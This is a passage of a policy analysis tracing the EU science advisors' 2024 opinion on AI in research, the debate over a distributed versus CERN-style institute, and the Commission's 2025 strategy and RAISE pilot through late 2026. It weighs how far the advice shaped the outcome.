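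The advisors were free to use the foresight report, despite SAPEA's warning about its status, because experts' untested ideas can be worth recommending. But the advisors wrote in the preamble that their recommendations were based on scientific evidence, general knowledge and existing policy. From that description, a reader cannot tell that the closest known source for the mandatory watermark is a line in a list of workshop suggestions.

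## How was the opinion published, and what did the Commission do with it?

The advisors handed over their opinion in Brussels on 15 April 2024, 19 days after the date on its title page. EU Agenda (2024) listed a half-hour live stream starting at 11:45. Vestager and Ivanova received the opinion together with SAPEA's evidence review, and posed for photographs with Grobert, representing the advisors, and Fabijańska, representing SAPEA's working group.

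European Interest printed both commissioners' statements. Vestager called the recommendations concrete and said there was no better way to boost the use of AI in research than to ask scientists what they needed. Ivanova said the advisors had supplied "a wealth of solid evidence and practical advice to inform our future actions". Neither statement endorsed EDIRAS or committed the Commission to anything else.

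SAPEA published its evidence review, its guide to EU policy and the foresight workshop report on the same day. The Commission had received the foresight report at the end of 2023, but the public got its scenarios and the recommendations together. The Scientific Advice Mechanism held a two-hour, in-person public event that afternoon.

The advisors finished the manuscript in March, according to the opinion's imprint, but none of the documents explains why it wasn't published until April. The most likely reason is that everyone waited for the ceremony, since the SAM normally delivers its evidence and recommendations together and SAPEA's review was also due only in late March.

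### Two catalogue records

The EU's Publications Office has two records for the opinion, which can confuse anyone citing it. The version released in April has the identifier 10.2777/08845 and is labelled the first edition. A later record, 10.2777/46863, has its own catalogue number and ISBN. By August 2024, the SAM's one-page summary directed readers to the later record.

Librarians would treat the two versions as separate publications, because each has its own numbers for the PDF and the printed copy. But the later record isn't labelled a second edition and lists no changes. It gives 108 pages, against 98 for the first, and the extra ten could come from a revision or just a new layout. It therefore helps to name the version when quoting by page number.

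### One site or many?

Most of the press coverage was about the institute. Times Higher Education's *Create European institute for AI research, Brussels told* presented it as a challenge to the few corporations that dominate AI. The loudest critics had already been campaigning for a different European AI institute, a "CERN for AI". SwissCore's *Idea for new EU institute on research with AI* reported two of their objections: EDIRAS had no real central hub, and it should serve industry and governments as well as science. Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024) added a third complaint, the lack of a concrete budget.

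The best-known critic was Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen University and a member of the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe. On the day the opinion came out, Hoos wrote that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". The three lead advisors replied on 9 May. Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024), in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, admitted that they had found no consensus among scientists on whether the institute should be distributed. They gave three reasons for their choice:

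- AI can help every discipline only if universities and individual scholars across Europe have fair access to the institute.
- A single centre could draw the best people away from their universities and companies, and the EU would then need other policies to compensate.
- Reviewers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, had called its centralised governance "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole community.

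The third reason is weaker than it looks, because the quoted criticism is about who ran the Turing Institute, not how many sites it had. A central laboratory can have a representative board, and CERN is an intergovernmental organisation. The advisors also said they based their proposals on SAPEA's evidence review, but the case for a distributed institute was their own.

The argument became more important on 18 July 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen presented her political guidelines for a second term as Commission president. She proposed a European AI Research Council, modelled on CERN, "where we can pool all of our resources" (Reddel and Pataki, 2024, *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*). Grobert welcomed the proposal the same day but warned that the design "really matters". She told European Interest that a distributed model would avoid some of the pitfalls of "a single monolithic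 entity".

Max Reddel's think tank, the Center for Future Generations, took the opposing view that September. *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) presented a CERN for AI as a way to secure Europe's economy and geopolitical standing, and to steer AI towards trustworthy systems. That requires Europe to build its own advanced models, which is easier with the computing power, money and best engineers in one organisation.

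Much of this disagreement is about what the institute is for. Hoos and Reddel have the better argument if it is meant to compete with the largest AI companies, because small teams in twenty countries are unlikely to do that. But a central campus does little to help a historian in Tallinn or a biologist in Porto use AI well, and it may take away the colleague who could have helped them. The Commission had asked the advisors about helping researchers use AI, while von der Leyen's proposal was closer to competing with the companies. The Center for Future Generations later suggested doing both, with a central core to build general-purpose models and networks of researchers around it.

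### The 2025 strategy

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a plan for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres where companies and researchers could train AI models, and described it as "akin to" CERN. Nebojša Nakićenović, the advisors' deputy chair, called it a great initiative and "consistent with" their advice, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). The plan matched their advice on computing power, but EDIRAS was also supposed to offer training and curated data.

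The Commission was preparing a strategy for AI in science at the same time. On 23 May 2025 the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, adopted conclusions titled "Towards the EU strategy on AI in science". The Commission also ran an online consultation, which drew 166 pieces of feedback and almost 600 responses, according to EU Reporter's *Second AI4Science workshop* (2025). At a follow-up workshop in Seville on 12 June, participants asked for money to create and curate scientific datasets and for less fragmentation between countries. Lars de Nul, from the Commission's research department, told them that the strategy would support both the use of AI in science and research on AI itself. That scope was broader than the question the advisors had answered.

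The strategy's main project changed its name during these months. The consultation was titled "paving the way for a European AI research council", and the joint reply from four laboratories, CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL's *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), repeats that title in its heading. The final text, the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), came out on 8 October and instead paves the way for the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). RAISE is a "virtual institute", meaning it coordinates computing power, data, people and money belonging to others, so it is much more distributed than von der Leyen's CERN-like council.

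The Commission launched the RAISE pilot at a summit in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. In its strategy, it had promised the pilot €108 million from Horizon Europe, but ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025) gives the figure as €107 million. Of the pilot's funding, €75 million is for research networks and doctoral training, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. Horizon Europe is also to pay up to €600 million for researchers' computing time at the gigafactories. The Commission aims to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to over €3 billion, but that covers far more than RAISE.

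Scientists at the summit liked the idea of RAISE more than its budget. Jan Palmowski, secretary general of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities, supported it but said the full version would need "much more ambitious funding". Others worried about delays. Most of the pilot's money comes through Horizon Europe's calls for 2026 and 2027, so some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. That would be four or five years after the advisors asked for funding that could respond rapidly to international developments.

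Hoos was not satisfied either. In a February 2026 Science|Business article, *The European Commission is playing with words*, he and Morten Irgens dismissed the science programme as largely a bundle of Horizon Europe calls. They still wanted a single research centre with long-term public money.

### RAISE in late 2026

RAISE is still small. In June 2026 it was in its pilot phase and seeking members for its academic advisory board, with applications open until 4 September, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Under the strategy's timetable, the board was due to be created in the last quarter of 2025.

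A €3 million project called SCIANCE handles coordination for now. It brings together large scientific organisations in five pilot areas, including fundamental physics, and works "through a bottom-up approach" (Euro-BioImaging, 2026). The Commission intends to settle permanent governance and funding with the member states, universities and companies under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Until then, funding is uncertain. In *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, notes for applicants to a materials science network, the answer to whether follow-up funding is planned is "Not at present".

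On 15 October 2026, during that year's summit in Dublin, RAISE opened an online hub where researchers can find information and resources, including a registry of good practices. One entry is a tool on Galaxy, a data-analysis platform. According to *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy* (Chiang Jurado, 2026), the tool lets researchers in any discipline run AI models on images without computing power of their own. This is the kind of help the advisors had in mind, although the Galaxy community built the tool and RAISE only publicises it.

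The Commission also used the Dublin summit to ask companies and foundations for contributions in kind, such as access to models, computing capacity and software licences. The first to pledge included Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributors must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. The advisors had allowed for partnerships with companies, but they argued for a public institute partly because research labs depended on a few large firms for computing power. Free access from those firms is useful but could deepen that dependence.

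| | EDIRAS, as proposed in 2024 | RAISE, in its pilot phase |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Distributed institute, open to new nodes | Virtual institute, growing in phases |
| Purpose | Help researchers in any field to use AI | The same, plus research to advance AI itself |
| Main users | Public researchers, especially in fields that use AI little | Networks of leading researchers, plus a hub open to others |
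| Computing | Massive computing power and a cloud | Reserved time on EU supercomputers and future gigafactories |
| Data | Repository of curated datasets | Help with finding and filling gaps, through existing EU data schemes |
| Skills | Unit for advice, standards and training | Doctoral networks, fellowships and exchanges |
| Funding | Continuing public money, with no figure, and a separate funding council | Pilot of about €107 million, gigafactory access and private pledges; no separate council |
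| Governance | Mostly left open | Temporary secretariat and an academic advisory board; the rest undecided |

EDIRAS and RAISE are similar on paper. The biggest practical difference is that EDIRAS would have provided computing power and data itself, with ongoing funding, while RAISE mostly arranges access to what other bodies run. Their priorities also differ. One of the first RAISE networks is for materials science, which the strategy lists among the fields adopting AI fastest.

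### How much of this came from the opinion?

The strategy's first footnote cites SAPEA's evidence review to support the statement that AI is changing how scientists work. Its twelfth footnote says that the strategy is "informed by the recommendations of the Commission's Scientific Advice Mechanism". This is the best evidence that the opinion influenced the strategy, but it is weak because the footnote doesn't name the opinion or say which recommendations the Commission used. The strategy never mentions EDIRAS. For detailed evidence, it relies more on a report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which it cites four times.

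Some of the actions match the advice closely, though this doesn't prove that the ideas came from the opinion. The advisors asked for AI models built for science and for investment in laboratory robots, and the RAISE pilot is to fund both. The strategy also includes a monitoring mechanism, but attributes the recommendation for it to the Heitor report, a separate 2024 report on EU research policy. The mechanism is mainly meant to track how fast scientists adopt AI, whereas the monitoring unit the advisors proposed was also meant to watch for harm.

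The SAM claims a larger influence for its advice. On its page about the advice, it says that von der Leyen's 2024 guidelines "directly" took up its recommendation, which then passed into the instructions for Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and into the Commission's 2025 plan for competitiveness. It also lists the Council's conclusions and the strategy as policy impacts. When the strategy came out, the Scientific Advice Mechanism (2025) posted that many of the actions, such as RAISE and a new AI observatory, reflected its advice.

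The claim about the guidelines is hard to accept as it stands. The timing fits, since von der Leyen wrote them three months after the handover, and her "European AI Research Council" sounds like the advisors' proposed "European AI in Science Council". However, the advisors' council was a funding body, while hers was meant to pool resources, as CERN does. The SAM makes the two look more alike by describing its recommendation as a facility for research "into AI", when the opinion proposed an institute for research *with* AI. Hoos's confederation had also been campaigning for a CERN for AI before the advisors reported.

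The Commission had already supported a policy of this kind in its December 2023 brief, so it would probably have written some kind of strategy without the opinion. The advisors may have had more effect on the institute's structure, because they argued publicly for a distributed institute when the president's model was CERN, and the Commission ended up with a virtual one. But the Commission may have had other reasons, including cost, since a virtual institute needs no campus and €107 million would not have built one.

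Some of the advice went nowhere in the strategy. There is no separate funding council, and no mandatory watermark.
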